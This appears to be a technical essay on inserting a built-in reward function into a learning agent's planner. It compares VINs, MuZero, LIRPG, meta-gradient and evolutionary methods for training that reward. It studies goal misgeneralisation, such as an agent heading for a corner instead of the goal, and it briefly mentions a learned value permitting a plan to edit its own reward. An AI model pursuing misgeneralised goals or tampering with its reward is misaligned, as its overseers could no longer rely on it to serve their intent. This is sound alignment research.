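Value iteration needs a list of states to sweep over, which a robot arm with continuous joint angles does not have. If the reward and the model of the world are both differentiable, the network can improve a plan directly. It starts with any sequence of actions, predicts the states that would follow, adds up the built-in reward and adjusts each action in the direction that raises the total:

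$$a_t \leftarrow a_t + \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a_t}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k R_\eta(s_k,a_k), \qquad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k).$$

Here H is the length of the plan, f is the model that predicts the next state, and α sets the step size. The reward must be smoothed because each adjustment follows its slope. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) describes the same scheme for systems that mix continuous and discrete parts, and replaces both the system and the reward with smooth approximations before taking gradients.

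Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, put such a planner inside a policy and trained them together. An encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into vectors. The planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the distance between the predicted final vector and the goal vector. The built-in reward is the negative of this distance. Training minimizes the difference between the finished plan and an expert's actions, rather than the distance itself, and sends the gradient back through every round of planning into the encoder and the prediction model. This trains both so that reducing the distance produces the expert's actions.

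The reward learned in this way was useful outside the network that learned it. Srinivas and colleagues took the encoder out and used its distances as the reward for training other simulated robots, including some with quite different bodies. Those robots learned image-based tasks much more effectively. So at least in this case, the learned reward described something about the task and was useful beyond the planner it was trained with.

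*Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) describes a more recent robot planner that keeps the scoring fixed. The planner samples many action sequences, scores them, and samples again around an average weighted toward the better ones. Almost all of these operations are differentiable, so training can improve the policy network through the planner while the parameters of the model that estimates clearance from obstacles stay fixed. The policy network has its own copy of the perception layers, with separate weights. This design is close to Wichers's frozen reward with a planner attached, but the fixed part is a learned model rather than a formula the designers knew to be right.

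### Tree search with the true reward written in

Hubinger's later suggestion borrows from MuZero, which plans by tree search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns the agent's observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a value and an initial estimate of a good policy.

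The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation works its way down a tree of imagined actions. It prefers actions with high average returns so far, with a bonus for actions that the policy network recommends and the search has rarely tried. At the bottom it adds one new hidden state and sends an estimate of the return back up:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l.$$

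The r's are the predicted rewards along the path, l is the path's length, and v_l is the value network's estimate for its last state. The agent tends to choose the action that the simulations visited most often.

MuZero is trained to match its predicted rewards to the observed rewards, its values to the observed results, and its policy to the search's choices. No gradient passes through the search. In a VIN, training on a bad move changes the reward map until the planner stops choosing that move. A bad move has no such direct effect on MuZero's reward, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the reward to stay stable.

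In Hubinger's version, the designers' formula replaces the predicted rewards, and the rest is learned. But MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, these states need not match the state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct an observation. A formula such as R_η depends on whether the agent is at the goal, so the designers have to add a decoder that extracts this from the hidden state. If the decoder is trained only to agree with observed rewards, it can learn to detect the corner instead of the goal, and the agent will then head for the corner even though the formula is exact.

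Training the decoder on the actual positions of the agent and the goal avoids this, at least for states like those in the data. It also takes away some of MuZero's freedom to represent only what matters for planning, which can be valuable. In *VPFlow* (2026), a study of planners that learn to reach goals from recorded data, models that learned to predict value planned better than models that learned to predict their own next hidden state, even when the latter had lower prediction error. On one dataset, the state-predicting model reduced its error to nearly zero by making its hidden state trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. A decoder trained on real positions shouldn't fail this way, because the network cannot make those positions trivial.

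Designers who have a simulator as well as the reward code have a simpler option. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used a simulator to search through real game positions, which reward code can score without a decoder.

### The value function as a second objective

Even when the true reward is written in correctly, a tree search also maximises a learned value. This value is the last term in the formula for G, and it estimates the rewards beyond the end of the path. Go gives no reward until the game ends, so for most of the game the reward terms are all zero and the search ranks moves entirely by learned values.

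Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with the goal ten moves to its right and the top-left corner ten moves to its left. Its reward formula is exact, but its value function was trained on maps where the goal was always in that corner, so it values squares by their distance from the corner. With a search depth of five, the agent receives the same five small penalties in either direction, about −0.05 in total. The value function gives 0.92 for the square five moves to the left and 0.74 for the square five moves to the right. Discounting these values and adding the penalties gives 0.83 for going left and 0.65 for going right, so the agent goes left, away from the goal.

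With a search depth of ten, the plan to the right reaches the goal and earns a return of 0.83 from actual rewards. No return in this world can exceed 1. If the value function's estimates stay within that limit, no plan to the left can score more than 0.81, so the agent goes right.

The essay *Reward Function Design* treats this as the usual form of goal misgeneralisation in agents that plan. Such agents generally judge a plan by the learned value function rather than the reward itself, and the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Carrying out the plan corrects the value function for next time, but that is too late for some plans, such as a plan to edit the reward. The essay's example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug because their learned values are against it, even though the brain's reward system would score it highly.

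Searching deeper reduces the influence of the value function only slowly. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, a value estimate 100 steps ahead still has a weight of 0.74. A VIN has no learned value function of this kind, since its values start at zero and come from the reward map, but K must then be large enough to cover the whole distance to the goal. Wang and colleagues' 5,000 repetitions show that this is possible in mazes, but it seems unlikely to be practical for a game of Go or a robot that operates all day. Designers who have to use a value function could at least train it on states the agent never visited, by scoring simulated continuations with the reward code, though they would again have to think of the right states.

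### Shared copies and ways around the planner

Hubinger would put several copies of the reward function in the network. A VIN in effect has one copy per square, or 256 on a 16×16 map, and they all use the same weights. Changing the reward function at one square therefore changes it at every square, so the agent has a single reward function that someone can plot and inspect.

Tamar and colleagues tested a related kind of sharing. Normally a VIN uses the same kernels in all K repetitions. When they gave each repetition its own kernels, success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with only a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. This doesn't quite test separate rewards, because all the repetitions still shared one reward map. But the kernels set how much the reward counts, so separate kernels let each repetition weight it differently. Sharing kernels improved the network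 and made it simpler, which is a good reason to give all copies of a built-in reward the same η unless something prevents it.

Some designs deliberately use several rewards. In a hierarchical version of the VIN, a planner on a coarse map computes values that enter the fine-grained planner as an extra reward channel. On 28×28 maps, this raised success from 97% to 98.1% and reduced fine-grained repetitions from 36 to 16. "Value Iteration Networks" describes the extra channel as a form of reward shaping, but the design doesn't restrict it to the potential-based form that would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Inspecting only the original reward map would miss part of what the agent was planning for.

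A more serious concern is that the network might choose actions without using the planner. The grid-world VIN cannot do this. Its output layer receives only the planner's action values, and the layers that produce the reward map process only a few squares at a time, so they cannot compute a route on their own. The general VIN design is less restrictive because it also gives the output network the raw observation.

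Tamar and colleagues used such a *bypass* in a task where the agent follows links through a children's version of Wikipedia to find a page that matches a query. They added the planner's output to the output of an ordinary network that matched links to the query directly. When the agent started from the home page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries with the combination and 1,025 with the ordinary network alone. When it started from random pages, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000 with the combination and 304 with the ordinary network. The planner helped when the agent first had to back out of the wrong category, but most of the successes evidently did not need it. Changing the built-in reward of such an agent might therefore have little effect on its behaviour.

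A bypass may also weaken the planner during training. When the network adds their scores before the final softmax, both receive the same error signal, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct move. If the bypass learns faster and gets the training moves right by itself, the error goes to zero, and the planner and its reward function stop learning.

MuZero has a milder version of the problem. Its policy network learns to imitate the search, and in Atari games MuZero played well with a single simulation, where the policy network alone picks the move. If someone corrected the reward afterwards, the policy network would keep favoring the old moves until further training changed it. A long search can override this, because the policy network's bonus for an action shrinks as the search tries that action more often, but a short search may not.

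A drawback of removing every bypass is that the planner's model must then contain everything that matters for the decision. In a task where a particle has to steer around obstacles, Tamar and colleagues' planner worked on a coarse 16×16 grid, and further layers turned its values into forces. The grid could not represent momentum, so those layers had to handle it.

### Would an inserted reward make training harder?

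Matthew Barnett guessed that adding a copy of the reward to a current model would make it harder to train. The VIN results seem to be evidence against this, since adding a planner with a trainable reward greatly improved performance on large maps. MuZero provides similar evidence. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced its search-based training with a standard method that learns action values directly, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score.

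*Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018), however, gives Barnett some support. It found that VINs' performance often swung widely between passes over the data and reached different final levels depending on the random seed, and that training could diverge after small changes to the training settings. The paper's alternative keeps the repeated sweeps over the map but replaces the value-iteration step with a general-purpose recurrent unit. This network matched or outperformed VINs across many mazes and was easier to train. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from repeated local computation, which suits mazes, rather than from an explicit reward.

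In later tests by Wang and colleagues, however, the looser network beat the original VIN on short paths but solved almost none of the 35×35 mazes with paths longer than 100 steps. Their own network, which is closer to real value iteration than either, solved nearly all of them. But without a softmax to make each kernel's weights positive and sum to one, its gradients exploded and it failed on every task. The value-iteration structure seems to help when it is designed correctly, but a partly correct version seems to hurt performance.

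A result from video understanding suggests building known structure into the network before training rather than adding it afterward. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) predicts the steps between the start and end of a task such as a recipe. Its differentiable planning layer finds the best sequence using a graph of which steps usually follow which. Training through that layer raised the success rate by about 5.7 percentage points across plans of different lengths, while adding the layer only after training made almost no difference. Like a known reward, the graph is information that the designers already have, and the rest of the network apparently had to be trained with it to benefit.

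Barnett was commenting on inserting a bare copy of a reward into a network with no planner. None of these systems does that, and Barnett's guess still looks reasonable for that case.

### Do capable agents have a separate reward part?

Rohin Shah was generally sceptical that an intelligent agent would consist of a "planning" part and a "reward" part. If it did, Shah thought a built-in reward could plausibly help somewhat but would not solve inner alignment, because the planner would query the reward in only a limited number of situations.

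MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, shows that a very capable agent can have separate components for predicting rewards and for searching. But its designers built in that separation, and the agent's preferences are still spread over the reward, the value function and the policy network.

A network that learns to plan by itself may not have a separate reward function and planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network plans by extending paths forward from a box and backward from a target until they meet. The first complete path then suppresses its rivals. In most levels the network appears to prefer short routes, because paths grow one square at a time and short ones usually finish first. To test this apparent preference, the researchers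 wrote two nearly complete paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network kept the longer path and deleted the shorter.

The Sokoban network's apparent preference for short routes is a side effect of how its search works. No component scores routes by length, so a designer has nowhere to insert a better score. This supports Shah's doubt as it applies to Hubinger's original proposal, since a planner like this one would not use the copies of the reward. The doubt is weaker for an agent whose designers build the planner themselves and prevent the agent from bypassing it.

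### Would the agent pursue the reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents do not generally come to pursue their reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly and learn no model of the environment, like the basic rule for θ on the grid. The essay therefore does not imply that a built-in reward is pointless for agents that use other methods.

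The essay discusses value iteration. If a drug on the far side of the world has a huge reward, repeated updates carry its value back to the agent's present state, and the resulting policy seeks out the drug. Turner answers that real agents never meet the conditions for this, because they don't try every action everywhere. That answer works for learning from experience, but less well for a planner inside the network, which carries values across imagined states that the agent need not have visited. In a VIN, a goal in an unfamiliar part of the map affects the agent's first move once K is large enough. Turner also allows that some training method might produce agents that do optimise reward, and says this would solve inner alignment in its literal form.

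Turner's argument still applies to the built-in reward itself if that reward is trainable. Designers build the planner to pursue the built-in reward, but η is a set of weights like any other, and the true reward affects it only through training updates. The planner therefore determines what the agent does with its built-in reward, but not whether that reward is the true one.

A reply in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even simple policy training can produce an agent that pursues reward. For example, if only the left of two levers gives reward, a basic network learns to pull it and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the other lever. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many such switches learns to change levers after a few failures, without further changes to its weights. The recurrent network can do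 this because it has information about reward while it acts, which a built-in reward is also supposed to provide.

Another reply in that discussion describes AlphaZero as optimising a mixture of predicted and actual reward. It cites random playouts as the source of actual reward, but those were part of the earlier AlphaGo. AlphaZero's search uses actual results only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. Turner has said elsewhere that reward would be the main target if most of the optimisation came from searching directly on it, but that AlphaZero mostly relies on a learned evaluator. Gwern replied that a deep enough search corrects the evaluator's errors and converges on the true reward. In the corridor example, Turner's description fits the agent that looks five moves ahead, and Gwern's fits the one that looks ten moves ahead.

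## Choosing what trains the reward's parameters

When the reward parameters η are trainable, the choice of loss largely determines what the built-in reward becomes. Existing systems use four kinds of training signal. The first is the policy's own loss, passed back through the planner into η. The second is an ordinary regression loss, which fits η to the rewards the agent observes. The third is a meta-gradient, which measures how η affected the latest policy update and whether that effect raised the true return. The fourth is an outer search, which trains whole policies under different values of η and favours the values that gave the best policies.

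These signals behave differently even in a *two-armed bandit*, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly pulls either arm A, whose true reward is 1, or arm B, whose true reward is 0. Its built-in reward has two parameters, a for arm A and b for arm B. The table shows how much one training step of size 1 would raise a, first when both parameters are 0 and then when they equal the true rewards.

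| Training signal | What it improves | Rise in a from a = 0, b = 0 | Rise in a from a = 1, b = 0 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy loss through the planner | The agent's choices | 0.25 | 0.20 | A backward pass through every planning step |
| Regression on observed rewards | The accuracy of the built-in reward | 1 | 0 | Very little |
| Meta-gradient | The policy after its next update | 0.0625 | 0.0615 | Second derivatives and noisy estimates |
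| Outer search | The policy at the end of training | No gradient | No gradient | Dozens of training runs |

A reward is a *fixed point* of a training signal if the signal leaves it unchanged on average. In the bandit, regression stops at the true reward, but the planner's loss and the meta-gradient keep changing the learned reward after it matches the true one. The outer search doesn't favor the true reward, because every reward that ranks a above b eventually produces the same policy.

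### Why a different reward can work better

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the standard argument for training a reward towards something other than the true one. It fixes an agent with its learning algorithm, a set of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole lifetime. The *optimal reward* is the reward function that produces the highest average fitness when this agent learns from it. Fitness here corresponds to the true return, and the definition doesn't require the optimal reward to resemble it.

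Singh and colleagues' first experiment uses a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Eating removes hunger for one step, but only if the agent is not thirsty. Drinking earns no fitness. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither.

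The best reward penalises a hungry agent for being thirsty, although fitness ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one did the same. Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for far longer but led to low fitness.

Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment, would eventually find the best policy from a reward based on fitness alone, but one lifetime is too short for that. The thirst penalty makes up for the slow learning. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. A later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a continuum in how directly rewarded behaviour relates to evolutionary success.

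Using this kind of reward in new situations is risky. For example, an agent with a thirst penalty would still make trips for water even if thirst no longer stopped it from eating.

### The policy's loss, passed back through the planner

Hubinger's three steps include no separate loss for the reward, so the ordinary policy loss would train it, as in a VIN.

In the bandit, a minimal planner reads a and b and picks arm A with probability p = σ(a − b). The true return is p, and its slope with respect to a is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when both parameters are 0 and still about 0.20 at their true values, because the agent pulls B 27% of the time and a larger a would reduce that. Training therefore raises a past its true value of 1. The slope shrinks as p approaches 1 but stays positive, so a keeps growing more and more slowly.

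An entropy bonus changes this. Many training methods add a small payment for keeping the policy random, which helps the agent explore. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses such an objective and shows that the best policy is then a softmax of the values. With a bonus of weight w, the slope in the bandit becomes

$$p(1-p)\left[1 - w(a-b)\right].$$

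Training now stops when a − b = 1/w. If w = 1, this equals the true difference between the arms, so designers could make the true reward a fixed point, up to a constant, by matching the entropy bonus to the planner's softmax. However, the trained agent would still pull B 27% of the time. With a more common weight of 0.01, as in Zheng and colleagues' Atari agents, the difference would grow to 100. That is harmless in itself, since scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy.

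The calculation also assumes that the planner predicts correctly. An entropy bonus would not remove the extra wall penalty that a VIN learns.

Computing this signal takes only one backward pass, although the memory for that pass grows with the number of planning steps. The signal also works on problems larger than mazes. Zheng and colleagues mention a 2016 system by Guo and colleagues that learned a reward bonus from Atari screen images. The bonus improved a tree search that used the game emulator as its model.

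### Regression on observed rewards

MuZero trains its reward predictions by regression. In the bandit, a squared-error loss (with the usual factor of ½) changes a by 1 − a each time the agent pulls arm A, so a rises from 0, falls from 2 and stays at 1. Regression also takes the least compute of the four signals, because it needs no gradient through a planner or a policy update.

The agent corrects parameter a only when it pulls arm A, and parameter b only when it pulls arm B, so if it stops pulling B while b is wrong, b stays wrong. For the same reason, regression on observed rewards cannot distinguish r from r′. Labelling unvisited states with the reward code would help.

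Regression has a more basic limitation for Hubinger's proposal. If the built-in reward starts as an exact copy, the regression loss starts at zero, so training on it leaves η unchanged. This is safe, but the reason to unfreeze η is presumably to adapt the reward to the rest of the network, and regression can't do that. Regression is more useful when the starting reward is only approximate, like a smoothed threshold or a fitted network, or when a decoder has to learn where the agent and the goal are.

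### The meta-gradient

In LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient; Zheng et al., 2018), the agent doesn't use the built-in reward to choose actions, so ordinary backpropagation from those choices gives no gradient for the reward's parameters, η. The reward affects only the next policy update, so LIRPG gets the gradient by differentiating through that update.

LIRPG first updates the policy on the sum of the true reward r and the built-in reward, which a constant λ scales:

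$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{sum}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad G^{\text{sum}}_t = \sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\left[r_i + \lambda R_\eta(s_i,a_i)\right].$$

Here α is the policy's step size. The aim is to find out how the true return J of the updated policy depends on η. Since η reaches J only through θ′, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')\;\nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

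The second factor comes from differentiating the update. LIRPG treats the old weights θ as constants, and the true reward does not depend on η, so only the built-in reward contributes:

$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda \sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{i-t}\,\nabla_\eta R_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This measures how far a small change in the reward would have moved each policy weight. The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the true reward, taken at the new weights. Estimating it properly would require a new episode with the updated policy. To save data, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the change of policy by dividing by the probability that the old policy gave each action:

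$$\nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta') \approx G_t\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where G_t contains only true rewards. The product of the two factors is the meta-gradient, and LIRPG moves η a small step along it after each policy update. In short, the method asks what reward would have made the last update better.

### The meta-gradient in the bandit

Let the policy have a single weight θ and pick arm A with probability p = σ(θ). It trains on the built-in reward alone, with step size 1. The expected update is

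$$\theta' = \theta + p(1-p)(a-b).$$

The true return after the update is p′ = σ(θ′), so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p'}{\partial a} = p'(1-p')\;p(1-p).$$

When a = b = 0 and p = 0.5, the update leaves the policy unchanged, so p′ is also 0.5 and the meta-gradient on a is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. It is 0.0615 when a has its true value of 1, and still 0.0175 when a is 10. Both factors are always positive, so the meta-gradient never moves a back toward 1. The meta-gradient on b has the same size and the opposite sign.

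The meta-gradient shrinks only because the policy settles. When the agent picks A 99% of the time, the meta-gradient is about 0.0001. The final value of a therefore depends on where it started and how quickly the policy learned. If η is also updated with step size 1, and everything starts at zero with an even policy, a levels off at about 0.7 and b at about −0.7. If a and b start from their true values of 1 and 0, they end at about 1.36 and −0.36. The agent learns to pick A in both cases.

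The wrong values start to matter when the available arms change. Suppose the designers add an arm C with a true reward of 0.9 and set its built-in reward to 0.9. An agent with a = 0.7 that maximises its built-in reward will switch from A to C and lose 0.1 of true reward on every pull.

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) interpret the formula as showing that, after one small step, the meta-gradient increases the inner product of the policy gradients for the true reward and the built-in reward. This inner product grows when the two gradients point in more similar directions, but also when the built-in gradient gets longer. To reduce the second effect, they subtract β times the built-in gradient's length. If only directions were compared, the true reward multiplied by any positive number would be among the best answers.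 Their practical version does not fix the scale, however. In the bandit, a − b would grow while p(1 − p) is larger than β and shrink afterwards.

A hard limit on the reward's size does not make it accurate either. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a case where every reward must lie between −R_max and +R_max. A designer who wants the fastest improvement starts by giving the worst action −R_max and every other action +R_max. Once the learner drops the worst action, the designer lowers the reward of the second-worst, and so on until only the best action still earns +R_max. The learner then behaves perfectly, but the final reward function does not show whether the second-best action was nearly as good or disastrous.

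### What LIRPG achieved

In 2018, Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, then a standard policy-gradient method, and tested it on 15 Atari games. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. The agents with a learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them. They also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive, except on Space Invaders and Asterix. These results probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four of another weight and reported the best results, while A2C kept its default settings.

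The tests on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, are more convincing in this respect because every task used the same settings. To make learning harder, Zheng and colleagues accumulated the true reward and gave it to the agent only every 20 steps. LIRPG improved on PPO, another standard method, in four of five tasks and did worse on the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant.

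They also trained policies on the learned reward alone. These policies performed about as well as those trained on the sum of the two rewards on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward evidently contained enough information to teach a robot to run. But they used it only for training, not for planning, so the result does not show that an agent could safely plan with it.

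### Training the policy further before judging the reward

LIRPG evaluates a reward by its effect on a single policy update. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, place it within a more general two-level problem. The policy maximises the built-in return in the inner problem, and η maximises the true return of the resulting policy in the outer problem. They compare this to tuning hyperparameters, where the weights minimise training loss and the hyperparameters minimise validation loss.

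Zhang and colleagues derive the full meta-gradient for this problem, which has several terms. LIRPG keeps the term that runs through the latest update's estimate of how good each action was, and omits the effect of η on the earlier updates that produced the current θ. Further terms appear only if the policy takes η as an input.

Their own method does make η an input to the policy. The weights in the last layer of the reward network set the gains and biases of the policy's final layer, so changing them immediately changes the agent's actions. This gives a direct gradient and avoids differentiating through learning. On the robot Hopper, the direct gradient alone worked better than both LIRPG's term and a combination of all the terms they tested.

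This result is less encouraging for a built-in reward than it looks, because the direct gradient treats η as extra policy weights. It improves the agent's actions whether or not the reward network's outputs are meaningful. Zhang and colleagues add a loss that keeps the built-in return close to the true return. Without it, the reward could presumably become quite arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues' method reached higher final performance than PPO and LIRPG on several MuJoCo tasks, although it was sometimes slower in the first half of training. LIRPG did not improve final performance in these tests and was sometimes unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. That would explain the difference from the 2018 results, because their tests gave the ordinary reward at every step instead of delaying it and giving it in lumps.

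Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, go further and let the policy train until it converges. They don't backpropagate through the whole training run. Instead, they use the fact that at convergence the expected policy update Δ is zero. If the reward changes slightly, θ must move to a new point where Δ is zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

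$$\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\eta}.$$

The calculation needs only the final policy, so memory does not grow with the number of updates. The inverse would be too large to compute for a neural network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with a short series of matrix–vector products. They also built a version that stores every update, but its memory and computing time rose steadily with the length of the inner training, and they do not recommend it. More recent work, such as *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), avoids these second derivatives.

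In the plain bandit the policy never converges, because a larger θ is always slightly better. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 added to its training, the policy settles at θ = a − b. The meta-gradient on a is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both parameters are zero. This is the same gradient as in the planner-read agent. A policy trained to convergence chooses as an exact planner would, so both signals also push a past its true value.

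### A reward that makes up for the learner's mistakes

Gupta and colleagues assume that designers have a true reward and a rough hint, such as a bonus for progress. Their built-in reward is a weighted sum of the two plus a learned term, and the weights can vary from state to state. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and can score up to 500, they tested a bad hint that rewarded the agent for copying a poor policy. Adding this hint directly to the true reward gave a score of 9. Training the weights raised the score to 475.5, compared with 487.2 for a good hint.

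One experiment used a grid world with +100 at the goal and a misleading hint of +50 for entering the central square. An agent could collect this bonus repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. Training made the weight on the hint negative, so the learned reward penalised entering the central square, although the true reward for doing so was zero. The penalty helped the agent reach the goal, but it misrepresented what the designers wanted.

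Gupta and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible reward can correct errors in the learning algorithm. For example, common policy-gradient methods omit a discount factor that the exact gradient requires, and a suitable built-in reward can make their updates equal to the exact ones. This correction is similar to a VIN's wall penalty, except that it compensates for a faulty update rule.

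One part of their method moves the built-in reward away from the true one. They let training choose the policy's discount factor and penalise large values, which favours rewards that give useful feedback immediately. They note that if the reward equalled the optimal action values, the agent could identify the best action at once. A reward trained this way makes sense only with the discount it was trained for. Optimal action values work well as a reward with a discount of 0, but on the small map with +1 at the goal and −0.01 per move, they would lead a planner with the usual discount of 0.99 to avoid finishing. Stepping back and forth beside the goal would yield about 0.97 per move forever, while finishing would yield 1 once.

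### Scoring whole training runs

An outer search tries a reward, trains a policy on it, measures the policy's true return and uses that score to choose the next reward. Because the search doesn't need derivatives through training, designers can use any learning algorithm inside the loop and any form of reward, including programs with if-then conditions.

Designers can also choose which environments to measure the score in. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies in one set of environments and scores them on validation performance, to find rewards that generalise. Validation maps with the goal away from the corner would expose a reward for reaching the corner instead of the goal, but designers who thought of such maps could just as well add them to the training set.

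In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) treat the reward function as a second reinforcement-learning agent. Its actions are rewards, and it learns from how well the policy does on the task. The policy's updates are part of its environment. This method needs only first derivatives, and its memory use doesn't depend on how the policy learns. The drawback is noise, because the method doesn't use what the designers know about how rewards change the policy. Each update of the reward function used data from 30 newly trained policies. On simulated robot-arm tasks with varying goal positions, policies trained on the learned rewards for 4,000 steps succeeded more often than policies trained on hand-written rewards. The learned reward function received only sparse success signals as input, although its training had used the hand-written rewards.

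*Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (DERL) also uses an outer search, in which Cheng and colleagues train a language model to write reward formulas. In each round, the model writes eight formulas, each formula is used to train a separate policy, and the policies are scored on held-out tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes the formulas whose policies scored above the group's average more likely. Cheng and colleagues say that DERL approximates the meta-gradient. It does this by trial and error, without passing a gradient through the policies' training, whereas LIRPG differentiates the policy update itself.

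They tested DERL on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and ScienceWorld, which contains simple science experiments. The formulas combined the final success signal with average progress scores for the beginning, middle and end of each attempt. These are the success rates, in per cent, with a small language model as the policy:

| Reward for the policy | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
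|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Plain average of the four signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| DERL | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, keeping the best policy between rounds | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The language model's formula could have used only final success, which is the true reward in these tasks. The search arrived at formulas that mixed it with other signals because they trained better policies. The large gain on new types of household task shows that training on an inaccurate reward can produce behaviour that generalises better, as measured by final success. The gain was small on mathematics problems, where a correct answer is already a strong signal. DERL scored 60.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 58.8% for rewarding correct answers alone.

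The last row of the table is harder to interpret because each round in that version starts from the best policy of the previous round. The final policy has therefore trained on a sequence of rewards, and the last reward formula by itself might not train a new policy nearly as well.

Early in the search, the formulas often multiplied signals together, so a single zero made the whole reward zero. Sums and ratios with bounded values gradually replaced these products. The search selected rewards that were easy to learn from, regardless of accuracy.

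On ALFWorld, the search took about ten rounds of eight policies, or 80 training runs, before the final one. The mathematics search took about 64 runs of up to 3.5 hours each. This might be acceptable for a reward with three numbers, like the grid-world formula, but it would be a poor way to set thousands of weights in a neural reward.

### Useful rewards and true ones

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example of a reward that is useful but not true. It extends the meta-gradient from one update to an agent's whole lifetime, which can span hundreds of episodes. Backpropagating through thousands of updates was impractical, so Zheng and colleagues cut off the gradient after a fixed number of them and trained a value function to estimate the return over the rest of the lifetime. The reward network's output also depends on the agent's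 entire history so far.

In one of their grid worlds, objects A and C give rewards of 1 and −1, and the two swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, while the agent was still collecting the better object. This made the policy less certain, so it adapted faster when the swap came. That helps a policy in training, but a planner that used the same reward would start avoiding the best object while its reward was still 1.

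These learned rewards did carry over to new agents, and could train agents whose left and right, and up and down, were swapped, agents with extra diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. Policies transferred from earlier training did poorly when the moves were swapped. A learned reward can therefore contain knowledge about the task, mixed with guidance on how to learn it. An agent that acts directly on the built-in reward needs that knowledge, but the guidance on learning may mislead it.

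Few theoretical guarantees protect against the mixture. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by the guarantees they provide. It puts LIRPG and the method by Gupta and colleagues in the same class as an earlier two-level method, and notes that no theorem shows the earlier method leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

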